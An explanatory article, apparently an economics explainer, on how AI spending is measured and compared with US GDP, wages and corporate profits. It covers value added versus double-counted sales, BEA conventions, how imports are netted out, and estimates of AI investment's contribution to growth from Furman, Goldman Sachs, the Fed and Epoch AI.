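# How much money goes into AI, compared with GDP, wages and corporate earnings

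## What counts as AI spending and what it is compared with

Spending on artificial intelligence (AI) includes what customers pay to use it and what technology companies pay to build it. Customers include households that subscribe to chatbots, banks that buy tools for writing code, and government agencies that pay for document search. Technology companies spend mostly on data centers and the specialized chips inside them. Both kinds of spending are now large enough that economists compare them with gross domestic product (GDP) and with the economy's total wages and corporate profits.

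Those comparisons depend heavily on which AI total is used. For 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta gives about $280 billion, built up from what buyers spend, while the research firm Gartner gives a worldwide total of about $2.6 trillion, which includes chips and servers as well as the software running on them. Gartner's figure is about nine times as large, but both could be right, because the first measures how much customers pay for AI and the second measures how much money changes hands anywhere in the AI industry. Dividing the second figure by GDP gives a percentage that is hard to interpret.

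### Purchases, investment and revenue

*AI purchases* are what firms, households and governments pay for AI services, software and related equipment for their own use. *AI investment* is spending on long-lived assets for producing AI, mainly data centers, chips, servers and power equipment. Companies report this as part of capital expenditure (capex), which covers all spending on long-lived assets. Amazon's capex, for example, also includes its warehouses. *AI revenue* is what companies take in from selling AI models, AI applications or the computing that runs them.

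Purchases and revenue are partly the same money. A $20 subscription is a purchase for the customer and revenue for the seller. But AI companies also sell a great deal to one another, and those sales are revenue too, so total AI revenue can be much higher than what customers outside the industry paid.

The financial press also uses "investment" for buying a stake in a company, which is not AI investment in the sense above. For example, Microsoft put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, between 2019 and 2023. Microsoft got a claim on future profits in return, but the money built nothing until OpenAI spent it.

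### From the customer to the chip factory

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes the industry behind an AI subscription. The customer may pay an AI lab directly or pay an application company that builds its product on someone else's model. AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train leading models and sell access to them. They sell chatbots and similar software by monthly or annual subscription, and raw access to their models, usually priced per million tokens (a token is roughly one word).

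Running the models takes a huge amount of computing. Several labs rent most of it from cloud providers, the companies that own data centers and lease out their capacity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 65% of the world cloud market. The owners of the largest data centers are known as hyperscalers. These three are the core of that group, and most writers also include Meta and Oracle.

The hyperscalers in turn buy chips and servers, and here the supply chain extends beyond the United States. American companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most of the chips, but TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in Korea do most of the manufacturing. Servers are assembled in Asia, the United States and countries such as Mexico. Axios reports that AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025.

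AI purchases are at the top of the chain, where money first enters from outside. AI investment is near the bottom, where cloud providers pay for buildings and hardware. Every company from the application company down to the cloud provider receives AI revenue.

### One $100 subscription

Suppose a household pays $100 for an AI application. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, and they leave out electricity, rent and everything else the companies buy.

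| Seller | Sales | Paid to the next seller | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| AI lab | $60 | $45 | $15 |
| Cloud provider | $45 | $25 | $20 |
| US chip designer | $25 | $10 | $15 |
| Foreign chip factory | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Total | $240 | $140 | $100 |

The five companies' sales add up to $240, but the household paid only $100, and no other money came in from outside. The $10 that reached the chip factory is counted five times, once in each company's sales. Any total that adds the sales of labs to those of cloud providers and chipmakers includes some of this double counting.

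The remedy is to count only each company's value added, which is its sales minus what it paid other firms for inputs. (Strictly, the calculation starts from output, which includes goods made but not yet sold.) Each payment to a supplier is subtracted in the buyer's row and added in the supplier's, so payments between companies cancel, leaving the household's $100. GDP is the sum of value added in one country. Four of the five companies in the table produce in the United States, so this subscription adds $90 to US GDP and $10 to the GDP of the country with the factory.

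The $240 also depends on how the work is divided among companies, while the $100 does not. If the lab and the cloud provider merged, the $45 invoice between them would disappear and total sales would fall to $195, although the work and the machines would be the same. Google helps design its own chips, runs a cloud business, trains the Gemini models and sells a chatbot, with few outside sales in between, whereas OpenAI buys computing from other companies. Adding up sales therefore makes an industry of companies like OpenAI look bigger than an industry of companies like Google, even if customers pay both the same amount.

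### How an AI purchase enters GDP

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that compiles US GDP, can reach the figure by three routes. It can add up value added, as above. It can add up incomes: compensation of employees, the operating surplus of businesses, depreciation, and taxes on production and imports less subsidies. Or it can add up spending by final users:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

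Final demand is spending by final users, the buyers who do not use up what they buy in making something else for sale. A US household's $100 AI subscription counts as consumption, or as a US export if the subscriber lives in Germany. In both cases, BEA subtracts the $10 of imported chip manufacturing and gets $90, the same answer as before.

The outcome changes when a firm buys the subscription, because the subscription is then an intermediate input, something the firm uses up in making its own product. Suppose a law firm with no other suppliers bills households $1,000 a year for wills and divorces. It now pays $100 for the AI application and keeps its fees the same. Households still spend $1,000, which already includes the cost of the subscription, so final demand doesn't change. The law firm's value added falls to $900, the American part of the AI chain gains $90, and US GDP falls by the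 $10 import, to $990.

GDP rises if the tool helps the firm do more work. If clients buy $150 of additional work, spending on legal services reaches $1,150 and GDP reaches $1,140. The accounts record the whole increase in consumer spending as legal services and don't connect it to AI.

AI purchases can equal 1% of GDP without making up 1% of GDP. The comparison is still valid, just as people compare government debt with GDP even though debt is not part of it. But if firms' AI subscriptions equal 1% of GDP, it doesn't follow that AI produces 1% of GDP, or that GDP would be 1% lower without AI.

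Whether a firm's purchase counts as an intermediate input or as investment depends on accounting conventions, and some of these are rather fine. Three BEA economists, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, work through several cases. In one, a telephone company pays a software house $100 to develop a customer-service application with AI in it. The application is a lasting asset, so BEA records $100 of investment, and GDP rises by $100. (The software house bought $20 of inputs from other industries. Total output in the example is therefore $120, the same double counting on a small scale.)

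In another case, a software house pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the finished program for $100. The $25 is an intermediate input because the licence is so short. GDP therefore rises by $100 rather than $125, with $25 of value added at the AI company and $75 at the software house. Highfill and colleagues warn against treating the $25 as AI's contribution to the program. If the code generator made the programmers faster, that gain is part of the software house's surplus, and statisticians cannot separate it from the rest.

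In their remaining case, the telephone company builds the application itself, spending $50 on research and $50 on programming, and BEA records $100 of investment even though nothing was sold. A survey of AI sellers would miss that money, and a survey of AI buyers probably would too. BEA treats research and development as investment, while companies mostly book it as a running cost, so what a lab spends on developing a new model can count as investment in the GDP statistics without appearing in the lab's capex.

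These conventions change. For example, BEA started treating software purchases as investment only in 1999, according to Highfill and Samuels (2026) in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Such a reclassification raises measured GDP even when production has not increased.

### Chips that last for years

Cloud providers buy chips in advance and run them for several years, so the chips are investment. The table of the $100 subscription simplifies this by treating them as if they were used up within the year.

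Suppose the provider buys $100 of chips that last four years, a cost of $25 a year, and $40 of the price goes to the foreign factory. In the first year BEA adds $100 of consumption (the household's subscription) and $100 of investment, then subtracts $40 of imports, so GDP is $160. In each of the next three years it records only the $100 subscription. GDP over the four years totals $460.

The household has paid $400 in that time, of which $40 went abroad. GDP is $100 higher than the remaining $360 because it counts the chips twice, first as investment when the provider bought them and again in the price of the subscriptions they helped to produce. BEA is correct to do this because GDP is a gross measure, which doesn't deduct for equipment wearing out. Subtracting $100 of depreciation brings the total down to $360. But adding several years of AI investment to AI purchases from the same years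 also counts the hardware twice, so the sum overstates what AI costs.

Timing also affects the comparison. In the first year, the provider spends $100 on chips and takes in $45 from the lab. AI investment can far exceed AI purchases during a construction boom, but that alone does not show that the investment will lose money, which depends on what customers pay in later years.

### No line for AI in the accounts

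BEA does not publish the value added of the AI industry, and Highfill and Samuels state that the US national accounts have no line item for AI. The detailed tables behind GDP distinguish three types of powered circular-saw blade for woodworking, but they have no product category for AI alone, so AI software is counted as software and AI chips as semiconductors. Use is no easier to observe than production, because firms often get AI free or bundled with something they were buying anyway. If an office-software company adds an AI assistant and raises the price of the whole package, two careful people could give quite different estimates of how much of the bill is an AI purchase.

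BEA's standard tool for measuring subjects that cut across industries is the satellite account. Its statisticians pick the relevant products, estimate what share of each belongs to the subject, and calculate the value added. They estimate that the digital economy made up 10.0% of US GDP in 2022 and the marine economy 1.8%. To build an account for AI, they would have to decide what to include (data-center construction, for instance, is arguable) and would probably need data from private vendors. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) note that a new account often takes years to develop, and they wrote in April 2026 that little is still known about the production of AI.

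In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) treat the AI sector as a single economic entity and arrive at a preliminary "AI GDP" of about $250 billion for the United States in 2025, or 0.8% of the country's $30.8 trillion GDP. Because this figure is meant to measure production, it can be read as a share of GDP, whereas a sales total cannot. They also estimate that AI GDP is growing by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality, because a dollar buys so much more AI than it did a year earlier. That rate describes the volume of AI produced and is not comparable with growth in dollars spent, which has been far slower.

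### The three denominators

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes BEA's current and past figures. Its *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* puts US GDP at $32,475 billion in the second quarter of 2026. This is an annual rate, meaning what the country would produce in a year at that quarter's pace. Compensation of employees, which covers wages, salaries and benefits, was $16,350 billion in the same quarter, or almost exactly half of GDP, according to the St. Louis Fed's *National Income* (2026) series.

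Corporate profits were about $4.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. The St. Louis Fed's *Corporate Profits with Inventory Valuation Adjustment (IVA) and Capital Consumption Adjustment (CCAdj)* (2026) ends with the first quarter, at $4,392 billion, and BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives an increase of $384 billion for the second. The sum is approximate because BEA updated its accounts in September and may have changed the first-quarter figure.

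| US total, second quarter of 2026 | Annual rate | $100 billion as a share | 1% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $32.5 trillion | 0.31% | $325 billion |
| Compensation of employees | $16.3 trillion | 0.61% | $163 billion |
| Corporate profits | about $4.8 trillion | about 2.1% | about $48 billion |

More recent data would barely change these shares. BEA estimates that current-dollar GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter and that profits rose by a further $206 billion, which implies GDP of roughly $33.0 trillion and profits of roughly $5.0 trillion. At those levels, $100 billion is 0.30% of GDP and 2.0% of profits.

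The profit figure covers all US corporations, listed or not, before income tax. The two adjustments in its name remove gains that come only from price changes on inventories, and replace the depreciation that companies claim for tax with BEA's estimate of how fast their assets wear out. The figure therefore differs from the profits that companies report to shareholders and from the earnings of the firms in a stock index.

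All three totals are for the United States, so they are suitable for comparison with American spending. Dividing worldwide sales by US GDP does not give a share of US GDP, because worldwide sales include sales in other countries.

The same $100 billion also affects profits differently depending on what it buys. If firms spend it on AI subscriptions, their profits fall by the full amount that year, less anything the tools save or earn them, and part of the money becomes profit for the sellers. If hyperscalers spend it on chips, they use up the cash immediately, but their profits barely change at first because depreciation spreads the cost over the life of the equipment. With a four-year life, the charge is $25 billion a year.

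## AI investment in official statistics, and how much of it adds to US GDP

The US national accounts have no line for AI, so economists estimate AI investment from broader categories, mainly computers, software and data center construction. The Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at about 2.5% of US GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. He also estimates that the buildout has made GDP only about 0.3% larger than it would otherwise be. Most of the gap comes from imports, since factories abroad make most of the servers that American companies buy.

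### What the official series include

BEA's series for investment in computers and peripheral equipment is the closest to a measure of AI investment, because it includes the servers that hold AI chips, the most expensive items in a data center. This investment is now roughly $400 billion a year, nearly three times its 2023 level, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). The series also includes ordinary office computers, which BEA does not report separately. Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, assumes that AI accounts for the overwhelming share of the recent increase. That seems reasonable, since it is hard to think of another reason for firms to nearly triple their spending on computers in three years.

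Some economists use a wider BEA category, information processing equipment, which adds communication equipment but also medical instruments, photocopiers and printers.

Software investment is harder to interpret. In 2025, it was about three times as large as investment in computers, as Carpinelli and colleagues point out, and most of it probably had little to do with AI. The series also misses many AI purchases, because BEA counts firms' short-term AI subscriptions as intermediate inputs rather than investment. Software investment could therefore rise quickly for reasons unrelated to AI, or stay flat while firms' AI bills doubled.

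The Census Bureau's construction series covers only the buildings, which are a small part of a data center's cost. Data center construction was running at about $41 billion a year in July 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The series is still a useful early signal, because builders have to finish the structure before the servers can be installed.

Several other kinds of spending could arguably count as AI investment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by Federal Reserve Board economists Paul Soto, Mason Thieu and Jeffrey Allen, counts construction of power facilities, which includes new supply for factories and homes as well as data centers. It leaves out communication equipment, which includes the networking gear in data centers but also mobile phones and broadcast transmitters. Only some economists count research and development, which includes the labs' spending on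 new models.

AI investment as a share of GDP reflects rising prices, but its contribution to real GDP growth excludes them. BEA's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 showed that, after adjusting for price changes, investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in computers and 9.6% in software (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). Computer prices had been falling, but they rose at a 13.1% rate that quarter (Baker 2026, *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*), so the dollars spent on computers must have grown at a rate of roughly 55%.

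### Investment above trend

Economists often try to remove ordinary computers and software by comparing actual spending with an older trend:

above-trend investment = actual investment − trend investment

Furman projects forward the 2015–2022 trend, from before the boom, in spending on computers, communication equipment and data center construction. Actual spending began to exceed this projection in mid-2024, and the excess reached 1.3% of GDP, or about $430 billion a year, in the third quarter of 2026. By this method, nearly half of the $840 billion would have been spent even if the old trend had continued.

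The result depends on which categories and years go into the trend. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, based their trend on 2011–2022 and used a wider set of categories, including software, research and development, and power construction. They found that US GDP was about half a percentage point larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been on trend.

The weakness of the method is easier to see after splitting actual investment into AI investment and ordinary investment:

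above-trend investment = AI investment + (ordinary investment − trend investment)

The answer is right only if the part in brackets is zero, meaning that ordinary investment has followed the old trend exactly. Nobody can check this because ordinary investment isn't observed separately. The assumption was fairly safe in 2023, but in the almost four years to late 2026, interest rates, tariffs, chip prices or the normal growth of cloud computing could have pushed ordinary investment off that trend. Soto and colleagues warn that such estimates may become less reliable for this reason.

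Small errors in the trend's growth rate also compound. Suppose ordinary investment was $100 billion in 2022, and one economist projects growth of 5% a year while another projects 8%. Their trends differ by about $14 billion in 2026 and about $37 billion in 2030, and their estimates of AI investment differ by the same amounts.

The method can understate or overstate AI investment. If companies delay replacing ordinary servers to pay for AI servers, ordinary investment falls below trend and the method understates AI investment. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) reports some evidence of this from Goldman Sachs economists, who found that AI investment displaces other technology investment. The method overstates AI investment if growth in ordinary cloud computing would have sped up after 2022 even without AI.

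In August, Goldman put AI investment in 2026 at about $600 billion, or some 2% of GDP. In November, it forecast that annualized spending on AI-related hardware and intellectual property would pass $900 billion by the end of 2026 and reach $1.4 trillion, nearly 4% of GDP, by the end of 2027, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). The August figure is a total for the year, while the November figures are year-end rates, which are much higher than the full-year total when spending is rising fast.

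### What happened to other investment

US data center investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and overall technology investment grew by 50%, according to McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)*. But total private productive investment stayed flat relative to GDP, because spending outside technology, software and research fell.

The total has probably risen since then. Furman, writing in November 2026, finds that business investment has reached its highest share of GDP since 1982, but that private investment other than computers, communication equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Nonresidential construction excluding data centers and power fell 13% over the past year after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell 22%.

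It is less clear how much of that decline AI caused. Baker argues that the boom is taking real resources away from other projects, and cites reports of businesses unable to find construction workers. Knightley attributes two of the weakest areas to other causes, with construction of technology plants falling back as subsidies from the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act ran out, and housing held back by high mortgage rates and poor affordability. Goldman's economists found that AI investment crowded out some other investment, by raising corporate borrowing costs and competing for construction, but less than one might expect.

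This matters for GDP because most of the money spent on a warehouse goes to work done in the US, while most of the money spent on servers goes to work done abroad. If a company cancels a $100 million warehouse and buys $100 million of imported servers instead, total investment is unchanged but GDP is lower.

### Subtracting imports

When an American company buys foreign-made servers, BEA adds their cost to investment and subtracts it again as imports, because the investment line includes everything American firms bought, wherever it was made. The subtraction is often misread as a sign that the servers reduced American production. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) cites an estimate by analysts at the firm Euler that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter of 2026, and concludes that AI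 investment is holding the economy back for now. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the same machines are also added to investment.

According to economist Menzie Chinn's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP growth that quarter as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, so the net contribution was close to zero.

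Economists can also use the import share of each component to estimate how much data center investment goes to American production. Furman assumes that imports supply close to 90% of the computers, 80% of the communication equipment and 10% of the construction, or 75% of the total. On that assumption, $100 of data center investment includes $25 of American production. He notes that the trade data suggest an even higher import share.

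Matching imports to investment is imprecise because customs categories are no more specific to AI than BEA's are. Minneapolis Fed economist Michael Waugh found that computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. An economist who counts data center construction as AI investment but subtracts only imported computers will miss imported transformers and chillers.

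### Estimates of the contribution to growth

Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy subtracted technology imports from BEA's figures for investment in information processing equipment and software in the first three quarters of 2025. In the first quarter, this investment contributed more than 1 percentage point to GDP growth before the subtraction, but computer imports were rising at an annual rate of 236%. After subtracting technology imports, they found a contribution of almost 0.3 points in the first quarter, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third.

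They put the average contribution at about 20% of GDP growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures add up to closer to 15%. Consumer spending contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the same quarters, which is much more in total, even though technology investment reached a record that year.

Another estimate from the same source, based on value added by industry, is 0.5 percentage points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, or roughly 40% of growth in that half-year. It is higher partly because it includes services that technology companies produce and sell, as well as the equipment they install. It probably overstates AI's contribution because it also includes a great deal of ordinary IT work.

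The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published a larger number. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) put the contribution of AI-related investment to real GDP growth at 0.97 percentage points for January through September 2025, as reported in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* (O'Trakoun, 2026). The categories are information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data center construction. Because all four are investment categories, the 0.97 appears to be a figure before imports are subtracted, and it is close to the Bank of Italy's gross figure.

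The St. Louis Fed also estimated that AI-related investment made up 39% of GDP growth. A press article, *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ To US Economic Growth Last Year*, applies this figure to the third quarter of 2025 alone, probably by mistake. The figure matches the first three quarters together, when GDP growth averaged about 2.5% and AI-related investment contributed 0.97 percentage points of it.

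Soto and colleagues give the most explicit method. For each category, the main part of their calculation is

contribution to growth ≈ share of GDP × annualized real growth

A category worth 1.2% of GDP that grows by 8% in a quarter, or 32% at a simple annual rate, adds about 0.38 percentage points to annualized GDP growth. The full formula has a small second term because BEA compounds quarterly growth over the year, while the simple version multiplies it by four. The estimate of AI's contribution sums the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities, computers, and net exports of computers, peripherals and parts. The net export contribution is negative when imports rise faster than exports.

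One problem is that some imported computers go to households, and those are consumption. To allow for this, the authors scale the trade contribution down by a weight:

weight = capital goods ÷ (capital goods + consumer goods)

They calculate this share from total US trade in each kind of goods, separately for imports and exports. If capital goods were 70% of the combined total, they would subtract 70% of computer imports from AI investment. This rough correction probably subtracts too little. Servers have driven the recent surge in computer imports, so the share of these imports going into investment is probably higher than the average for all goods.

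Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, compared several definitions of technology investment using the same data. Technology investment accounted for 50% of GDP growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 if it includes all information processing equipment, software and data center construction. Counting only computers as equipment lowers the share a little, and subtracting net imports of computers and semiconductors lowers it further.

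| Estimate | Period | Before imports | After imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First quarter of 2025 | over 1 point | almost 0.3 points |
| Rubinton and Patro | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.97 points | not given |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

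The contribution after imports rose from 0.14 to 0.73 points in consecutive quarters. The jump reflects the timing of shipments more than growth in AI investment, so a single quarter's figure is not much use. The two quarters average about 0.4 points, close to the Bank of Italy's average for the previous three quarters.

Knightley's import adjustment is much smaller than the others. One possible reason is that he accounts for the surge in chip prices by dividing the dollar value of imports by a producer price index for electronic components. The faster that index rises, the less real imports grow, and the less he subtracts from GDP growth. He considers the resulting 36% slightly too high and settles on about a third.

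Software is probably a bigger source of disagreement. Epoch AI shows that investment in computers and net imports of computers have risen almost in step, so the equipment itself adds roughly nothing to measured growth. Most of the rest of these estimates is software, along with some construction. The Fed and ING calculations count all software growth as AI-related, which Knightley says is an assumption. If firms would have bought most of that software anyway, AI's contribution would be well below 0.4 points.

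Goldman Sachs's estimates are at the low end. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025. In November 2026 his team put the boost to real GDP growth at about 0.1 percentage point, because most of the money goes to imported chips and servers (方, 2026, *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩*). Reuters reports that Goldman forecasts a boost of 0.2 points in 2027, or 0.6 points including semiconductor investment that the official figures undercount.

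At the other extreme, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimated that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to US growth, as reported in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). That is within the range of the estimates that don't subtract imports and well above any that do.

### From 92% of growth to 0.3% of GDP

Furman also produced the best-known statistic about the AI boom. In September 2025, he calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP in the first half of that year but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Without those categories, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

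Others soon repeated the number without its qualifications. Wells (2026), in the Richmond Fed magazine article *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, describes it as the share of growth due to AI investments. But the two categories include all business software and all photocopiers, and the calculation doesn't subtract imports.

In Buyside Digest's interview *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, Furman separated the mechanical accounting exercise from the question of how the economy would have differed without the data centers. Without them, the country would have imported fewer chips and interest rates would probably have been lower, which would have helped other sectors. He told his readers in 2025 that lower interest rates and electricity prices might have made up for very roughly half of what the AI boom provided.

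In his 2026 study, Furman tries to answer that second question using FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets, about 60 of them estimated from decades of data. He runs the model with and without the above-trend investment and compares the results.

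Of the 1.3% of GDP in above-trend spending, about 1 percentage point went on imported equipment, leaving roughly 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the model, those producers and their workers spend some of the extra income, which raises demand further. But the economy was already at what the Fed considers full employment, with inflation above target, so the model's Fed raises interest rates in response, which reduces housing and other interest-sensitive investment.

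GDP was about 0.3% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than it would have been without the AI buildout, and the unemployment rate was about 0.1 percentage point lower. If spending stays at the 1.6% of GDP it is on track to reach by the end of 2026, the effect on GDP grows to about 0.45% by the end of 2028. If spending keeps rising by another 0.5% of GDP each year, the effect grows to about 0.7% instead.

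The 92% and 0.3% figures can both be right because they measure different things, and most of the gap between them can be explained. GDP grew at an average annual rate of about 1.6% in the first half of 2025, so 92% of that growth was about 1.5 percentage points. The Bank of Italy's estimates for the same two quarters, which subtract imports, average about 0.45 points, or 28% of growth. Subtracting imports therefore removes most of the effect, even before accounting for interest rates.

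The percentage also looks large because the economy was growing slowly. If GDP had been growing at 3%, the same 1.5 points would have been half of growth. The 92% is a share of growth over six months, while the 0.3% is the difference in the level of GDP after more than two years of above-trend spending. Spread over that time, 0.3% is a little over 0.1 percentage point of growth a year, about what Goldman finds.

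The stock market boom seems to matter as much as the construction. Seven companies closely tied to the buildout account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch, and shareholders spend some of their gains. When Furman adds the AI stock gains to his simulation, GDP is about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

Other estimates of this wealth effect vary a lot. A Banque de France study by Bigot and Espic, which Chinn cites in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), attributes about half of the 2% growth in US consumption in 2025 to stock gains. It assumes that households spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth. Knightley assumes 1.5 cents, because rich households own most of the stock and spend a smaller share of any gain, and estimates extra spending of about 0.44% of GDP. His estimate includes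 all gains in household financial assets since late 2022, many of which had nothing to do with AI.

Furman acknowledges that his simulation uses only one model, FRB/US, and leaves out any productivity gains from using AI. He also notes that the model is roughly symmetric, so an end to the boom would reverse these effects, taking about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second. A real crash might be less orderly. Chinn thinks that lower imports would roughly offset the lost investment, and that a fall in stock prices would slow consumption without making GDP shrink. But he adds that a disorderly fall would create uncertainty, which would also depress demand.

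### Chips that official data may not count as investment

All the estimates that subtract imports assume that BEA correctly records AI equipment as investment. If BEA records the import but misses the investment, these estimates are too low.

BEA generally treats semiconductors as intermediate inputs because it expects a manufacturer to build them into something else, as Elsie Peng, Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong of Goldman Sachs pointed out in a September 2025 note. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a chip that enters GDP only when someone buys the laptop containing it. The rule works for laptops but can fail when a data center owner buys chips itself and has them built into servers that it keeps, because nobody sells the finished machine. If the chips cost $100 million and came from abroad, the accounts may show $100 million of imports with no investment to offset them. In that case the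 imports lower measured GDP, although American production has not fallen.

Goldman's economists inferred the size of the problem by comparing manufacturers' shipments and trade data with recorded investment. In an earlier note, which Slashdot reposted, they estimated that BEA's method could understate the effect of AI investment on real GDP by around $100 billion. According to Business Insider's *AI's economic boost isn't showing up in GDP*, Goldman thought by September 2025 that AI had added $160 billion to the US economy, of which only $45 billion appeared in GDP. The missing $115 billion is almost 0.4% of GDP.

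Carpinelli and colleagues similarly suggest that statistical agencies may struggle to tell whole AI servers apart from generic IT imports, partly because companies buy them under confidential long-term contracts. They add that the servers' prices may be hard to measure because cost and performance are changing so quickly.

This objection is plausible, and it accounts for the whole difference between Goldman's two forecasts for 2027, 0.2 and 0.6 points. But the size of the effect is an inference that depends on how many of the chips sold in the United States went into data centers and how many went into cars, phones and other products whose sales BEA already counts.

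### Nvidia's missing exports

The other objection concerns exports. Nvidia often sells its foreign-made chips to foreign server makers before the chips reach the United States. Epoch AI argues that US GDP misses most of the value Nvidia adds by designing them.

In its example, which uses hypothetical prices, Nvidia pays contractors such as TSMC $10,000 to make a chip and sells it abroad to a server maker for $40,000. The server maker builds the chip into a server and sells that to an American data center owner for $50,000. Foreign companies have added $20,000 of value and Nvidia $30,000.

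| | Complete accounting | US statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data center owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports of Nvidia's value added | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

The import price includes Nvidia's $30,000, so BEA subtracts it along with the foreign work. That would be correct if the $30,000 had also been counted in exports, but customs officials recorded no export because no chip left the United States. There is no export of intellectual property either, because Nvidia pays TSMC rather than being paid for its designs. Apple's iPhones mostly avoid this problem because Apple imports the phones at the factory price and adds its markup when it sells them in the United States.

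The researchers looked for the missing money in every category where it might plausibly be, including goods exports, intellectual property, other services, and goods that US firms buy and resell abroad, but did not find it. BEA told them that US customs documents do not contain the information, because the goods never cross the US border, and that it is not available from other sources. International guidelines already call for counting such sales as exports. BEA has not done this in its core accounts, partly because it lacks the data and partly because of objections that counting goods made overseas as US exports would interfere with efforts to promote domestic manufacturing.

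Epoch AI estimates that the omission has lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year, which is as large as many estimates of AI investment's entire contribution. Not all of the 0.3 points should be added to those estimates, because Nvidia also designs chips for data centers in Europe and Asia, and that work is part of US production but not of US AI investment.

The 0.3 is also approximate because Epoch AI uses the operating income that Nvidia books in the United States as a stand-in for the missing value. This leaves out the wages of Nvidia's engineers, which are part of value added, but includes profits on any sales that the statistics already capture. Epoch AI's projection that the gap could approach two percentage points of growth by the end of 2028 depends on Nvidia's profits growing exponentially until then.

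BEA's income-based measure, gross domestic income, provides a partial check because it includes Nvidia's profits and wages. Yet it was 0.9% lower than GDP in the first quarter of 2026, so other errors must outweigh the chip income missing from GDP. One possible source of error is income that Americans do not report to the tax authorities.

Even if Epoch AI is right, Furman's results for jobs would probably not change much. Nvidia's profits are American income, but the company needs roughly the same number of engineers to design a chip whether it sells one million or two million. Building more servers does take more workers, but those workers are mostly in Taiwan, Mexico and Vietnam.

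## Investment counted from company filings and construction projects

Economists can also measure AI investment without the national accounts, either by adding up what the biggest builders report spending or by listing data center projects and estimating what each will cost. The total from company filings, after some corrections by Goldman Sachs, is about 1.8% of US GDP for 2026. Project lists extend further ahead, and the best-known estimate based on one averages 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That estimate depends mostly on how many of the announced data centers companies build.

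### What the hyperscalers report

American public companies report their capex every quarter, usually as purchases of property and equipment. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) adds up these figures for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, projected that it would exceed $800 billion for the year, more than the five companies' combined operating cash flow.

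The total depends on which companies are counted. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* counts only Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and puts their combined 2026 spending at up to $700 billion, based on their earnings calls.

Dividing $800 billion by US GDP gives about 2.5%, which matches the share in the official data, but the two figures cover different things. The hyperscalers' capex includes offices, warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, as well as data centers in Europe and Asia, which makes the 2.5% too high as a measure of American AI investment. The figure is also too low in some respects, because it leaves out AI data centers built by other companies. Soto and colleagues add CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that rents out AI chips, to their capex series. They warn that capex could increasingly understate the buildout as hyperscalers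 lease more of their data centers.

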